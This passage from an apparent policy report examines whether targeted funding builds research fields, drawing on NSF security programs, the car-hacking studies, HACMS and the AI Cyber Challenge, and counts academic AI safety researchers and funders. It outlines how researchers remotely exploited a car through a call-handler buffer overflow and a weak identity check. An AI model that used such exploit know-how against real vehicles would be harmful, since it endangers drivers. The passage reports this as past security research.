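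Courses are harder to track. There seems to be no national count of the courses and degrees that came out of the program. A count of degrees would miss much of the effect anyway, because a mechanical engineering student who takes two courses on embedded software may learn what the program was meant to teach but still graduates in mechanical engineering.

### What official reviews can tell us

NSF asks panels of outside experts, called Committees of Visitors, to review its programs every few years. They read the files on a selection of proposals and consider whether NSF handled them fairly and chose a sensible mix of projects. These reviews are a good way to catch carelessness or favoritism, but a favorable one is weak evidence that a field grew, because NSF could run a program flawlessly without adding any professors to the field.

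The National Academies, which advise the government on science, have studied cybersecurity research more broadly. The agencies involved often sponsored these studies. DARPA and NSF helped pay for the National Research Council's 2007 study, and the NSA paid for *Foundational Cybersecurity Research* (Millett, Fischhoff and Weinberger), with help from NSF. The 2007 study was still critical, and described DARPA's retreat from open research in some detail. But such studies are mostly about what research the country needs, which a committee can assess without counting the people who do it.

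The government has trouble counting even its own cybersecurity workers, and GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) called for better data on their number and cost. Counting professors should be easier, because universities publish their names. Nobody seems to have repeated Spafford's 2001 survey of 23 universities every five years, which would have cost very little and could have shown whether PITAC's target was realistic.

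## Does targeted money move researchers into a field or relabel their existing work?

Even a reliable count of security professors wouldn't show how many NSF had added, because academic security had other reasons to grow. Attacks on companies and governments became more common, employers wanted graduates who could stop them, and universities needed people to teach those graduates. Cyber-physical research benefited as sensors became cheap enough for almost any engineering laboratory. Security research also grew in countries where NSF funds little, although their governments had their own programs.

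Growth can also attract funding. Program officers look for subjects that already interest good researchers, and NSF opened its CPS program only after years of workshops. So a subject that NSF chooses may have been about to grow anyway.

### How to isolate a program's effect

The most convincing test would compare people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one. Suppose an agency funds every security proposal that scores above 80, and 100 applicants score 81 while another 100 score 79. The two groups should be much alike apart from the money. If 60 of the winners and 45 of the others work mainly on security five years later, the grants moved about 15 people into the field. The other 45 winners would probably have worked on security without the grants.

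Cyber Trust would have been a good program to test. In 2004 it turned down about 65 proposals that reviewers had judged worth supporting, and those applicants could have served as a comparison group for the ones it funded. The two groups would have differed somewhat because program officers don't follow scores mechanically, but nobody seems to have published even a rough comparison.

Comparing winners and losers can also miss part of a program's effect, because writing a proposal can change what someone works on. If a call for proposals attracts 200 people to a subject, and half of the winners and half of the losers stay with it, the comparison shows no effect even though the call moved 100 people.

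Comparing topics avoids that problem. A researcher can ask whether papers on a funded topic increased faster than papers on a similar unfunded one, but then has to explain why the agency chose the first topic. The best studies of these questions come from medicine, energy and European research funders rather than from cybersecurity or CPS.

### The price of a small change

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Harvard economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research direction. He used targeted calls, in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, sets money aside for a topic it has chosen. He measured how closely each call resembled the earlier publications of scientists who could have applied, and looked at who applied and how much money was on offer.

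A grant's similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than the money offered. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). NIH would have to offer about four times as much money to persuade a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work. An early abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra amount at $1 million a year.

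One standard deviation is a modest move. In Myers's example, for scientists who had tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine and work on a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV would be about one standard deviation apart. A move from databases to computer security is surely larger.

The estimate refers to expected funding, which is the chance of winning multiplied by the size of the grant. In principle, Cyber Trust could have attracted researchers equally well by quadrupling its grants or by funding 32% of proposals instead of 8%.

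The price could be lower than Myers estimated. NIH staff said they use targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, and scientists may have been avoiding some of those topics for good reasons. Myers also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) summarizes a result from Myers that is less encouraging for field-building. Winners of the NIH grants at first published papers close to the topic of the call, but within a few years their work had moved away again.

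### The pivot penalty

Researchers who do change direction tend to have less impact. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Ryan Hill and colleagues analyzed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015. To measure how far a paper was from its author's earlier work, they compared the journals that each cited. Impact fell steeply as researchers moved further from their earlier work, a pattern they called the "pivot penalty". It appeared in every field and at every career stage, and has grown over time, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

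This doesn't prove that changing subject makes people worse at research, because some people move when their old work is going badly, and newcomers lack the contacts who help a paper get noticed. A reviewer for the Unjournal, which organizes public reviews of research, praised the study's data but thought it neglected the benefits of pivoting. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) also suggests that changing journal preferences or the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. *Nature*'s editors accepted the finding and argued that science should reward people who explore new fields.

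An agency that wants to build a field may be willing to accept the citation penalty. The first papers on a neglected problem have few specialists to cite them, and a decent paper on that problem can be worth more than an excellent one on a crowded subject. But professors have good reason to refuse, because their careers depend partly on citations.

### Is it cheaper to change direction in computing?

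Some of the costs Myers describes are lower in computing. A single piece of equipment for a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, whereas a cryptographer who takes up network security may need only a new server. In Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot*, the physicist Mark Raizen says the need for expensive equipment would have been a barrier to his change of field. CPS researchers who need cars or surgical robots face costs closer to those in biomedicine, as do AI researchers who need a lot of computing power.

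Whatever equipment their subject requires, professors who change fields have to learn a new literature, find new collaborators and compete with people who already have a reputation. Hill and colleagues found the pivot penalty across fields, so it probably applies to computing too.

Myers's general finding that scientists mostly apply for money close to their existing work therefore probably holds in computing. The exact price does not, because NIH grants are larger than typical NSF grants. A fourfold increase would raise an NSF award of $200,000 a year to $800,000, far more than most projects receive.

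### Do winners move further than losers?

Mancuso and Broström came closest to the test that nobody ran on Cyber Trust, in a study of 21 calls for proposals that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018 on topics it had chosen. They matched applicants with similar scientists who had not applied, and used software to measure how much each person's papers resembled the call before and after it. Applicants moved toward the topic more than the matched scientists did, but winners, on average, moved no faster than rejected applicants.

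There are two plausible explanations. One is that applicants read about the topic, meet collaborators and develop ideas, which they may pursue with other money if they lose. If so, a call for proposals steers many more people than it funds. The other is that applicants were already moving toward the topic, and the call merely showed who they were. Matching can't rule this out because it relies on scientists' past publications, not their plans.

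Results from American energy research look better for funders. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who had grants from the Department of Energy or NSF with similar scientists. After the award, the grant holders' work moved closer to the grant's topic than the other group's did. The effect was largest at ARPA-E, an energy agency modeled on DARPA that explicitly tries to attract newcomers. It was smaller for NSF's general calls.

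The Swedish and American results are compatible. Popp and colleagues made their comparison with matched scientists rather than rejected applicants, so their estimate may include the effect of applying. Their ARPA-E result still suggests that a program draws more researchers into a field if it seeks out outsiders.

*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes*, from the Research on Research Institute, compares targeted and ordinary grants in Norway and Switzerland. It reports no clear evidence that targeted grants changed researchers more, or more suddenly, than ordinary ones did. Preliminary results reported in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* had looked stronger, with a close match between targeted funding and publications.

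RoRI also found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, while the same researchers' work as a whole changed much less. Relabelling would produce this pattern if professors acknowledged the grant in whichever papers fit it. The pattern would also appear if professors spent, say, a fifth of their time on a new project and the rest on old ones.

### A braking car under three names

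Researchers adjust their language to suit the government. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) found in *Science under Threat* that in early 2025, after the release of a list of words that the Trump administration considered undesirable, economists at universities that rely heavily on NSF sharply reduced their use of those words in sensitive contexts. These economists were responding to a threat rather than an offer of money, and some may have changed their topics too. Still, the finding is a reason not to rely on titles and abstracts to show what researchers are working on.

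It can be hard to tell relabelling from a real change of subject. Suppose a professor of control theory proves in 2005 that an automatic brake will always stop a car before it hits an obstacle. The car travels at 20 meters per second and can slow by 5 meters per second every second, so it needs 40 meters to stop.

In 2009 the professor applies to the CPS program. It would be lazy to call the car a cyber-physical system and propose extending the same proof to trucks. The professor could write a better proposal after noticing that the computer controlling the brake can take 0.2 seconds to respond. The car travels another 4 meters in that time, so if the controller waits until the obstacle is 40 meters away, the car will hit it. To correct the proof, the professor must find out how late the software can be, probably with help from someone who studies operating systems.

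In 2023 the professor applies to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The car now has a neural network that estimates distances from camera images. If the network overestimates them by at most 10%, the car must begin braking when the estimate falls to 48.4 meters. Calculating that threshold is easy, but it is hard to guarantee the 10% limit in fog or on a road unlike any in the training data. The project is AI safety research if the professor tries to establish the limit, but mostly the 2009 work with a new title if the professor simply assumes it.

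A verification researcher, who proves that hardware or software meets its specification, could follow a similar path. Methods for showing that a chip always adds correctly can inspire methods for showing that small changes to a picture of a stop sign won't alter a neural network's answer. But these methods need a precise statement of what the system must not do, and nobody has one that covers everything a programmer means by "make the software pass its tests". Professors from these subjects will therefore tend to work on the parts of AI safety that resemble their old problems, and may leave much of alignment research untouched.

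### Waste or a source of methods?

Relabelling wastes money if the work would have happened anyway. When a program rejects nine in ten applicants, a polished proposal for old research can also displace a newcomer's. Relabelling also misleads the agency, which may count 50 projects on a problem that only ten groups are trying to solve. The other 40 groups have no attachment to the subject and can easily leave it.

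The opposing case is that new fields get most of their methods from older ones. CPS grew out of real-time computing and control theory, and its founders had good reason to use what they already knew. The pivot penalty supports this view, because researchers who move a short distance tend to do more influential work than those who start again. A new name can also bring together researchers who hadn't realized they shared a problem.

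Both arguments can be right about different grants in the same program. The invented professor's second proposal is useful because the old proof fails, so reviewers could ask what problem an applicant has to solve that their earlier methods could not. Besides looking at the papers that acknowledge a grant, agencies can check whether the group's students write their dissertations on the new subject.

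### Four ways to add people

An agency can pay for new PhD students, support early-career professors, help universities create new posts, or persuade established professors to change subjects.

| Method | When it can add researchers | What the evidence supports | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting established faculty | Within a year or two | Short moves, especially if the program recruits outsiders | They return to their old subject |
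| Funding PhD students | After five or six years | More money produces more PhDs | They leave universities or the subject |
| Early-career awards | During the award | Mixed results on risk-taking | They avoid a new subject until they have tenure |
| New faculty posts | When the university fills them | Very little direct evidence | Universities hire from one another |

Established professors are the quickest to recruit, and they can supervise students immediately. Raizen, who had unrestricted money from an endowed chair, told Physics Today that the safest way to switch is to phase out the old work while adding the new. That suggests an agency shouldn't be too disappointed if a professor gives a new field only part of their time at first. But Myers found that winners drifted away after a few years, which suggests that one grant is often not enough.

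The strongest evidence is that funding increases the number of PhDs. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, a study of American science and engineering graduates since 1950, finds that each additional student the government funds adds roughly one PhD. If universities were using federal money to replace other support, the increase would be much smaller. But the finding doesn't show that the students work on any particular subject.

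Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, tried to measure whether federal funding draws students into research on energy technologies such as solar power and batteries. Energy prices and government policy affect both funding and students' choices, so the team looked for years when Congress gave a technology more or less money than expected from its budget request and the political situation. A 10% increase in accumulated funding led to about 2% to 4% more dissertations, at a cost of $3 million to $6 million per additional dissertation.

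This is several times the average cost of a CPS dissertation, which is about $900,000 in program money. The comparison is rough, because universities receive only 40% to 60% of the Department of Energy's research money. But an additional dissertation should cost more than an average one, since some of the students would have chosen the subject anyway. The results are preliminary. The team also identified energy dissertations by words in their titles and abstracts, so relabelling could have made the funding look more effective than it was.

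Funding for professors and funding for students overlap. According to GAO, grants indirectly paid 69% of the full-time graduate researchers who had federal support in 2021.

A computing research program can expect a smaller share of its graduates to stay in universities than a medical program can. ITIF's *Don't Push STEM Talent Out* (2026) reports that in 2024 about 25% of new computing PhDs took postdoctoral positions in the United States, compared with 65% in biology and biomedicine. It also reports that among graduates who didn't take such positions, 28% in computing went into academia, compared with 50% in the health sciences.

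Some graduates also leave the country. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a quarter of research-active science and engineering PhDs trained in the US leave within 15 years, and that the rate is higher in AI. American technology still benefits from their work, but they no longer teach at American universities. The recent turmoil in federal funding could worsen these losses. In *Before the Exodus*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) found that barely half of the young scientists they surveyed thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier.

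Early-career awards reach people who already have a post but may not have settled on a subject. The Department of Energy (2026) offers five-year awards partly to stimulate new research directions. But *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023), which used a national survey about hypothetical grants, found that longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Mancuso and Broström, however, cite a study of European grants in which early-career winners were more likely than others to use the money for risky research. That study looked at what winners did rather than what people said they would do, but those winners may have been unusually confident.

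New faculty posts offer the longest commitment. If an agency paid $200,000 a year toward a post for five years and the university then took over, the agency would spend $1 million on a career that might last thirty years. But the university would have to want the post. The National Academies found that much of the demand for computing professors comes from growing enrollment, and a department that needs someone to teach programming may not care whether that person studies security.

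Someone also has to be available to fill the post. If NSF had funded 50 new security posts in 2001, universities would have had to fill most of them with people from other fields because security PhDs were so scarce.

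## Did the research change what industry built?

A research field can have plenty of professors, students and conferences without making any product safer. In 2005 the presidential advisory panel PITAC concluded that too little federally funded security research was reaching products or everyday practice.

Computing in general had a much better record. PITAC listed 19 areas where federal research had led to industries worth at least a billion dollars. It thought security was harder because buyers can't easily see what they are paying for. People notice a faster computer immediately, but a hospital that spends $200,000 on a security product and has no break-ins the next year can't tell whether the product stopped attacks or nobody tried. The market had stayed small, so neither start-ups nor large companies took much interest.

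PITAC wanted agencies to pay for measurements, data and test networks that would let people compare security products. It also proposed student placements in companies, a database where companies could look for useful results, and a fund to help researchers develop promising ideas. These measures would help a company find a good idea, but most wouldn't give customers a reason to pay for it.

Three well-known cases show how research can get past this obstacle, but not how often it does, since they are famous partly because they succeeded.

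### Taking control of a car

Around 2009 Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington and Stefan Savage of the University of California San Diego led a team that bought two Chevrolet Impalas and studied their computers. In 2010 the team showed that someone connected to the car's internal network could control almost everything, including the brakes. Because a carmaker could object that anyone with that much access could cut the brake lines instead, the team took control remotely in 2011.

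One of the attacks began with a phone call to the car, which had a cellular connection so that it could call for help after a crash. The software that handled calls accepted messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but the next piece of code was written for messages of no more than about 100. A longer message spilled into other parts of the computer's memory, where it could make the computer run an attacker's instructions. The message took about 14 seconds to send, and the car hung up after 12 unless the caller proved its identity. But the identity check was also faulty, and accepted certain wrong answers about one time in 256. A laptop could therefore keep calling until the car accepted its answer, extend the time limit, and call back with the long message. The team also carried out the attack by playing a recording from an iPod into an office phone.

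Almost all the flaws were where one company's software connected to another's. Carmakers bought finished components from suppliers and often couldn't read the code inside them, while each supplier tested only its own part. This finding applied to the whole industry rather than to one model of car.

The team's acknowledgments show that public money was important but don't credit any single program, listing five National Science Foundation (NSF) grants, an Air Force research program and several fellowships. An NSF award record shows that one of the five grants gave the University of Washington $720,000 between March 2010 and August 2014. That grant started two months before the team presented its first paper, so earlier money must have paid for most of the work behind that paper. According to the University of Washington's *They were very unsure what to do with us* (2021), Savage thanked NSF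 for supporting research that was "so speculative and off the beaten path". Oberlin College's *Computer Science Professor Stephen Checkoway Receives Golden Goose Award* reports that Checkoway, one of the lead students, said the research would have been impossible without NSF.

They were speaking as grateful recipients, at the time of an award that celebrates federally funded research. Still, it is hard to imagine a carmaker paying for this project. Savage told UC San Diego that when the team privately described what it had done to General Motors (GM), the company's engineers said nobody could make the brake controller turn off the brakes.

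### How the car industry responded

The dates below come mainly from GAO's *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2012 | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) created a research division for vehicle electronics, including cybersecurity |
| 2012 | SAE International, the car industry's engineering society, started two groups to write security recommendations |
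| July 2015 | Two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, and its maker recalled about 1.4 million vehicles |
| End of 2015 | Carmakers opened a center for sharing information about threats |
| January 2016 | SAE published a guidebook on designing secure vehicles |
| October 2016 | NHTSA proposed security guidance for the industry |

The University of Washington says GM and other manufacturers hired security teams as a direct result of the research. It also credits the team with the new unit at NHTSA, which previously had nobody with expertise in computer security. But *An Overview of NHTSA's Electronics Reliability and Cybersecurity Research Programs*, by NHTSA's Carter, Freeman and Hatipoglu, attributes the unit to internal deliberations and a National Research Council study that the agency funded in 2010. Gardner Business Media's *NHTSA Launches Anti-Hacking Research Unit*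 adds that NHTSA was also answering critics who said it lacked the expertise to investigate complaints about Toyotas that accelerated on their own. The car studies were probably one of several reasons NHTSA created the unit.

Safer cars took much longer to arrive than new committees. GM needed five years to fix the flaw completely, according to a *Wired* report cited by Fortune (2016). After the Jeep attack, Charlie Miller, one of the two researchers behind it, told Krisher (2015) that cars seemed no more secure than when the universities did their work. UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award* (2020) reports that Karl Koscher, the University of Washington's lead student on the project, was pleased that its lessons had reached new vehicle designs "just now rolling off the assembly line", ten years after the first paper.

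Part of the delay was unavoidable, because companies design a vehicle about five years before they build it and can't add many of the protections later. Cost was another obstacle. Of the 32 carmakers, suppliers and experts GAO interviewed, 13 mentioned it. A consulting firm had estimated that security would add 3% to 5% to the cost of a vehicle, and some interviewees doubted that carmakers could pass this on to customers. As of March 2016, nobody had reported an attack outside research that affected passengers' safety, so carmakers faced the problem PITAC had described. They would be charging customers to prevent attacks that nobody had yet reported.

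The industry's commitments were also weaker than the researchers' universities suggest. The University of Washington says all manufacturers adhere to SAE's security standards, but GAO describes SAE's 2016 guidebook as a recommended practice. NHTSA's proposal was also guidance, and the agency didn't expect to decide whether regulations were needed until at least 2018.

### HACMS

The car studies also inspired a DARPA program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), according to the University of Washington. HACMS ran from 2012 to 2017, and its researchers used mathematical proof to rule out whole classes of flaws in the software of drones, helicopters and cars.

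Much of the program relied on seL4, the small core of an operating system, which controls what other software can do. Its designers had proved in 2009 that the code does exactly what its specification requires. On a helicopter, seL4 can keep the camera's software separate from the flight software, so that an attacker who takes over the camera can't reach the flight controls.

DARPA hired hackers to test this on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2015 they were given control of one compartment and six weeks to break out of it, but failed. In February 2017 the helicopter flew over Arizona while hostile camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its main computer. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the attack compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the helicopter's safe operation.

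The helicopter project, led by the aerospace company Rockwell Collins, cost $18 million over four and a half years. Proving code correct took a lot of work at the time. The seL4 team had spent about 20 person-years proving roughly 8,700 lines of code correct, whereas a luxury car could contain 100 million lines. The HACMS engineers therefore proved the most important parts correct and isolated the rest.

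American field-building deserves only part of the credit. The Australian government had funded the development of seL4, and French researchers had written another important tool, a program proven to translate code without introducing errors. Universities in the United States took part in HACMS, but DARPA could build on work that other countries had supported for years.

The evidence of adoption is also limited. A successful test flight shows that the method works on a real aircraft, but equipping a fleet with it is a much larger step. NIO, a Chinese electric car maker, has since built a vehicle operating system on seL4. It might have done so without HACMS, although the program's demonstration of a helicopter that kept flying under attack was good publicity for seL4.

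### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a competition to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It began in 2023 and ended in August 2025 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to the results DARPA announced there, the seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used open-source software, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced repairs for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

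DARPA awarded $29.5 million in prizes over the whole competition, about as much as NSF was offering for a year of new research on cyber-physical systems. The winning team came from Georgia Tech, two South Korean universities and Samsung's research division. Security companies came second and third, and the finalists' systems used commercial AI models, so the achievement was far from purely academic.

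The competition also drew on much older university research. For example, the teams used fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random or malformed input until something breaks. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin introduced it around 1990, and the car team used it to break into the brake controller. A prize can quickly turn such methods into working tools, but only after someone has developed them.

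DARPA had the finalists release their systems as open source, and it offered another $1.4 million to teams that got the technology into software for critical infrastructure. The real flaws the systems found are the best early evidence that they are useful. But a repair protects nobody until the software's maintainers, many of them volunteers, accept it. A better test of adoption is whether maintainers keep using the tools after DARPA stops paying.

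### Why companies and professors found it hard to work together

The car team did not need GM's help to find the car's flaws, but researchers who want to design a better car or aircraft usually need a manufacturer. In May 2009, 31 people from companies and universities met in Virginia to discuss why it was difficult for the two to cooperate on cyber-physical systems. *Industry – Academy Collaboration in Cyber Physical Systems (CPS) Research* (Sztipanovits, Stankovic and Corman, 2009) summarized their conclusions. Janos Sztipanovits and John Stankovic were professors who had helped start the field, and David Corman worked for Boeing.

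Companies preferred to let someone else try a new method first, because new tools cost money and might fail. They also wanted mature technology, which didn't exist for many of the new products they were trying to build. Few treated the subject as a core part of their business, so they had little internal funding for it and hoped others would solve the basic problems.

The professors had their own reasons to avoid industry's problems. A researcher can spend months learning how an aircraft maker works before finding a question worth publishing, and it is easier to invent a problem that suits familiar methods. Universities also did little to reward professors for turning a prototype into software that others could use. A company needs an answer before its next product deadline, but a grant pays for research over a fixed period without guaranteeing a breakthrough. The two sides also had to negotiate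 who would own the results, and few people moved between universities and companies.

Sztipanovits and colleagues proposed a national initiative for pre-competitive research, whose results rival companies could share. Industry would define the challenges, and its engineers would work with academics in research centers. The centers would receive $5 million to $20 million a year for five to ten years, and each would test ideas on industrial equipment. Professors could spend a year or two at a company, and engineers could take temporary university posts even without a PhD.

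The plan called for $375 million a year from eight federal agencies or departments, and company contributions would bring the total above $500 million. NSF's share would have been $75 million, but its awards for cyber-physical systems averaged about $50 million a year from 2009 to 2025. NSF did create the shared online hub and regular meetings, which were much cheaper than the centers.

The people making these recommendations stood to benefit from them, but they were frank about the failings of their own institutions. Their most interesting argument was that basic research doesn't have to come years before practical use. A team might discover a general principle while solving an urgent problem for one manufacturer. The car studies support this, since the team learned something about the whole industry by examining one product. The studies also show a limit to close partnership, because GM's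 engineers knew how the brakes were supposed to work and so didn't believe they could fail as they did.

### Is security a science?

If security had well-tested general laws, companies might adopt research more easily. An engineer could look up which protections work and how well, instead of waiting for someone to break into each new product. In *SoK: Science, Security and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research and Paul van Oorschot of Carleton University examined how far the field was from having such laws. They found that security researchers made little use of practices that other scientists agree on and kept repeating the same methodological errors.

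Many claims about security can't be proved wrong. For example, an expert might say that a company must change its passwords every 90 days to be safe. If a company ignores this advice and has a break-in, that seems to confirm the claim, but if it has no break-in, that doesn't refute the claim, because an attack may still be coming. The field can therefore keep adding recommendations without dropping the useless ones. Mathematical proofs don't fully solve this problem, because a proof applies to a model of the system, and an attacker can do something the model leaves out.

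Jonathan Spring, Tyler Moore and David Pym replied the same year in *Practicing a Science of Security* that critics were holding the field to a standard from physics. Biologists have few universal laws, but they can explain how a disease spreads and test their explanations. Security researchers can similarly study how attacks work and learn from natural events when they can't run a controlled experiment.

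The rule that people must change their passwords regularly shows that such research can succeed. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina tested the rule on old accounts from their university. They found that people often made small, predictable changes, so an attacker who knew an old password could frequently work out the next. In 2017 the National Institute of Standards and Technology advised organizations to drop the rule.

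Spring and colleagues make a good case that security can be a science without having laws like those of physics. But Herley and van Oorschot's complaint about practice still matters to a company with a limited budget. GM could learn from the car studies that its cars were vulnerable and where to look for more flaws, but not how much safer each possible protection would make them.

### What the adopted research had in common

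Where companies or agencies acted on the research, someone had shown them a result on a real system. This probably persuaded more people than a paper about a simplified model would have. GM's engineers thought the attack on the brakes was impossible until the team explained how they had done it. The HACMS researchers had a helicopter that kept flying during an attack, and the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge ran their tools on software already in use.

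The people who had to act also had reasons other than selling more products. Carmakers worry about recalls and bad publicity. The armed forces own their helicopters and bear the loss if an enemy takes control of one. DARPA had already paid to find the flaws in open-source software and to write many of the repairs for its maintainers. Such incentives can get around PITAC's problem, because adoption no longer depends on customers paying extra for security whose benefit is that attacks don't happen.

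Manufacturers also needed employees who understood the research. Thirteen of the 32 people and companies GAO interviewed said the car industry had trouble finding or developing such expertise, and one carmaker had to choose between teaching security to engineers and teaching engineering to security specialists. A PhD graduate who leaves a university for a carmaker lowers the count of academic researchers, but may do more to make cars safer than another professor would.

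Adoption also took longer than most grants last. Eight years passed between the proof of seL4 and the Arizona flight, and ten between the first car paper and the vehicles that Koscher described. An agency that judged either project at the end of a three-year grant would have seen impressive papers and almost no change in what companies built.

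## How large is academic AI safety today, and who pays for it?

In 2025 about 130 people, including students and postdocs, worked in university groups that specialize in technical AI safety research. About 105 of them were in the United States. The total is similar to William Wulf's 2001 estimate that 100 to 200 people were doing serious research in computer security.

The figure of 130 is the sum of the university entries in a September 2025 list of AI safety organizations. The whole list includes about 620 full-time equivalents in technical research (two people who each spend half their time on it count as one). About 490 more work on policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of about 1,100. A similar estimate for 2022 came to 400.

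| Employer of technical researchers | Full-time equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, start-ups and independent researchers | 350 | 56% |
| University groups | 130 | 21% |
| Frontier AI companies | 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies | 50 | 8% |

These numbers are rough. One person estimated them, mostly from organizations' websites. The nonprofit Apart Research appears twice in the list, once with 10 people and once with 40. The list has 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where a member of the center counted about 18. It has only 15 at OpenAI and omits most Chinese universities.

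### Who counts as an AI safety researcher?

The list covers organizations known for AI safety, so it misses professors who work on the subject in ordinary computer science departments. There must be many of them. A search for AI safety terms in preprints found 351 papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. To account for all the 2025 papers, the 620 people on the list would each have had to write about six, without co-authoring any with each other. Some of the other authors probably work on safety full time. Others may use terms like "alignment" to make their abstracts more appealing, which is another case of the relabelling problem.

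Counting grant holders gives a different answer, because it includes people who probably don't identify with the field. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, leads a grant program called the Alignment Project. Its grant winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Neither is on the list, and both would presumably still call themselves economists.

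The choice of definition also changes the comparison with cybersecurity. The narrow count of 130 is closest to Wulf's estimate of serious researchers. In 2005, the president's advisers used a looser standard and estimated that universities had fewer than 250 cybersecurity specialists. By that standard, academic AI safety may well have passed 250, at least worldwide.

### Where the money comes from

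Until about 2020, nearly all the money for AI safety came from philanthropists, and most of it came from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). The organization mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It is still the biggest funder by far, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of donors. Its main AI fund lists 184 grants for 2025.

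Some of this money has built university centers. Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to the Berkeley center in 2016 and $55 million over five years to start Georgetown's CSET in 2019. But a large share now goes to organizations outside universities. One Coefficient Giving team, which tries to bring more people into the field, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its biggest recipients include fellowships, a career advice service and a shared research center in Berkeley. The nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments that year from Coefficient Giving and others, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

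Companies give outside researchers much less. The AI Safety Fund, which belongs to an association of frontier AI companies, awarded about $9 million in two rounds in 2024 and 2025. The companies probably spend far more on their own safety teams, but they don't publish comparable figures.

Philanthropic money connected to AI companies could soon far exceed all of this. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation pledged to give away $1 billion within a year across all its causes (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). The Next Web cites an estimate that the foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. A tenth of that, given away in one year, would be more than four times NSF's budget. However, most of the money may go to causes other than AI safety, and its value depends on the price of AI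 companies.

Researchers who study those companies would then depend on donors who own them. At least one funder has already faced a version of this problem. According to Manifund, a charitable funding platform, Coefficient Giving passed equity on to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its AI policy grants independent of companies that the policies affect.

### Have governments overtaken philanthropists?

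A dataset from July 2026, which traces the field's history since 2005, suggests that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. It records $764 million in individual grants and programs. Its compiler warns that it covers recent years more thoroughly than early ones, and that some of the government entries are announced budgets rather than money paid out. The five largest government entries show how much this matters:

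| Entry | Amount recorded (millions) | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 | £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, plus £27 million for the Alignment Project |
| ARIA, a British research agency | $74 | The whole £59 million budget of one program |
| Canada | $36.5 | The national AI safety institute's first five years, at CA$50 million |
| NSF | $20 | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which philanthropists partly funded |
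| Australia | $19.7 | A$29.9 million to set up a government institute |

Official pages confirm several of these amounts but show that only part of the money is for outside researchers. Canada's CA$50 million covers the whole institute, including projects that the government directs itself, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). Of that, CA$27 million is for independent research, according to the program's announcement as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2026). Australia's money is meant to help its government monitor risks and advise regulators, according to Pulse+IT's *New AI safety institute to launch* (2025). The Alignment Project is partly privately funded, with £5.6 million of its £27 million coming from OpenAI and more from other companies and donors.

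The dataset also misses a lot of recent philanthropy, because Coefficient Giving hasn't published a total for AI in 2025. The $150 million from one of its teams is almost half of the $339 million that the dataset records for all governments over several years. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million. These sums may include some work on other risks. Even so, philanthropists probably still pay for more AI safety work than governments do, although governments became a serious second source in 2023.

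The mix of funding sources may be different for universities, since much of the philanthropic money goes to nonprofits. Nobody seems to have added up what universities receive from each source.

### The Alignment Project

The largest program outside the United States specifically for alignment research opened in July 2025 with about £15 million. Academics, nonprofits and companies could apply, from any discipline. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the program received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board made the final choice.

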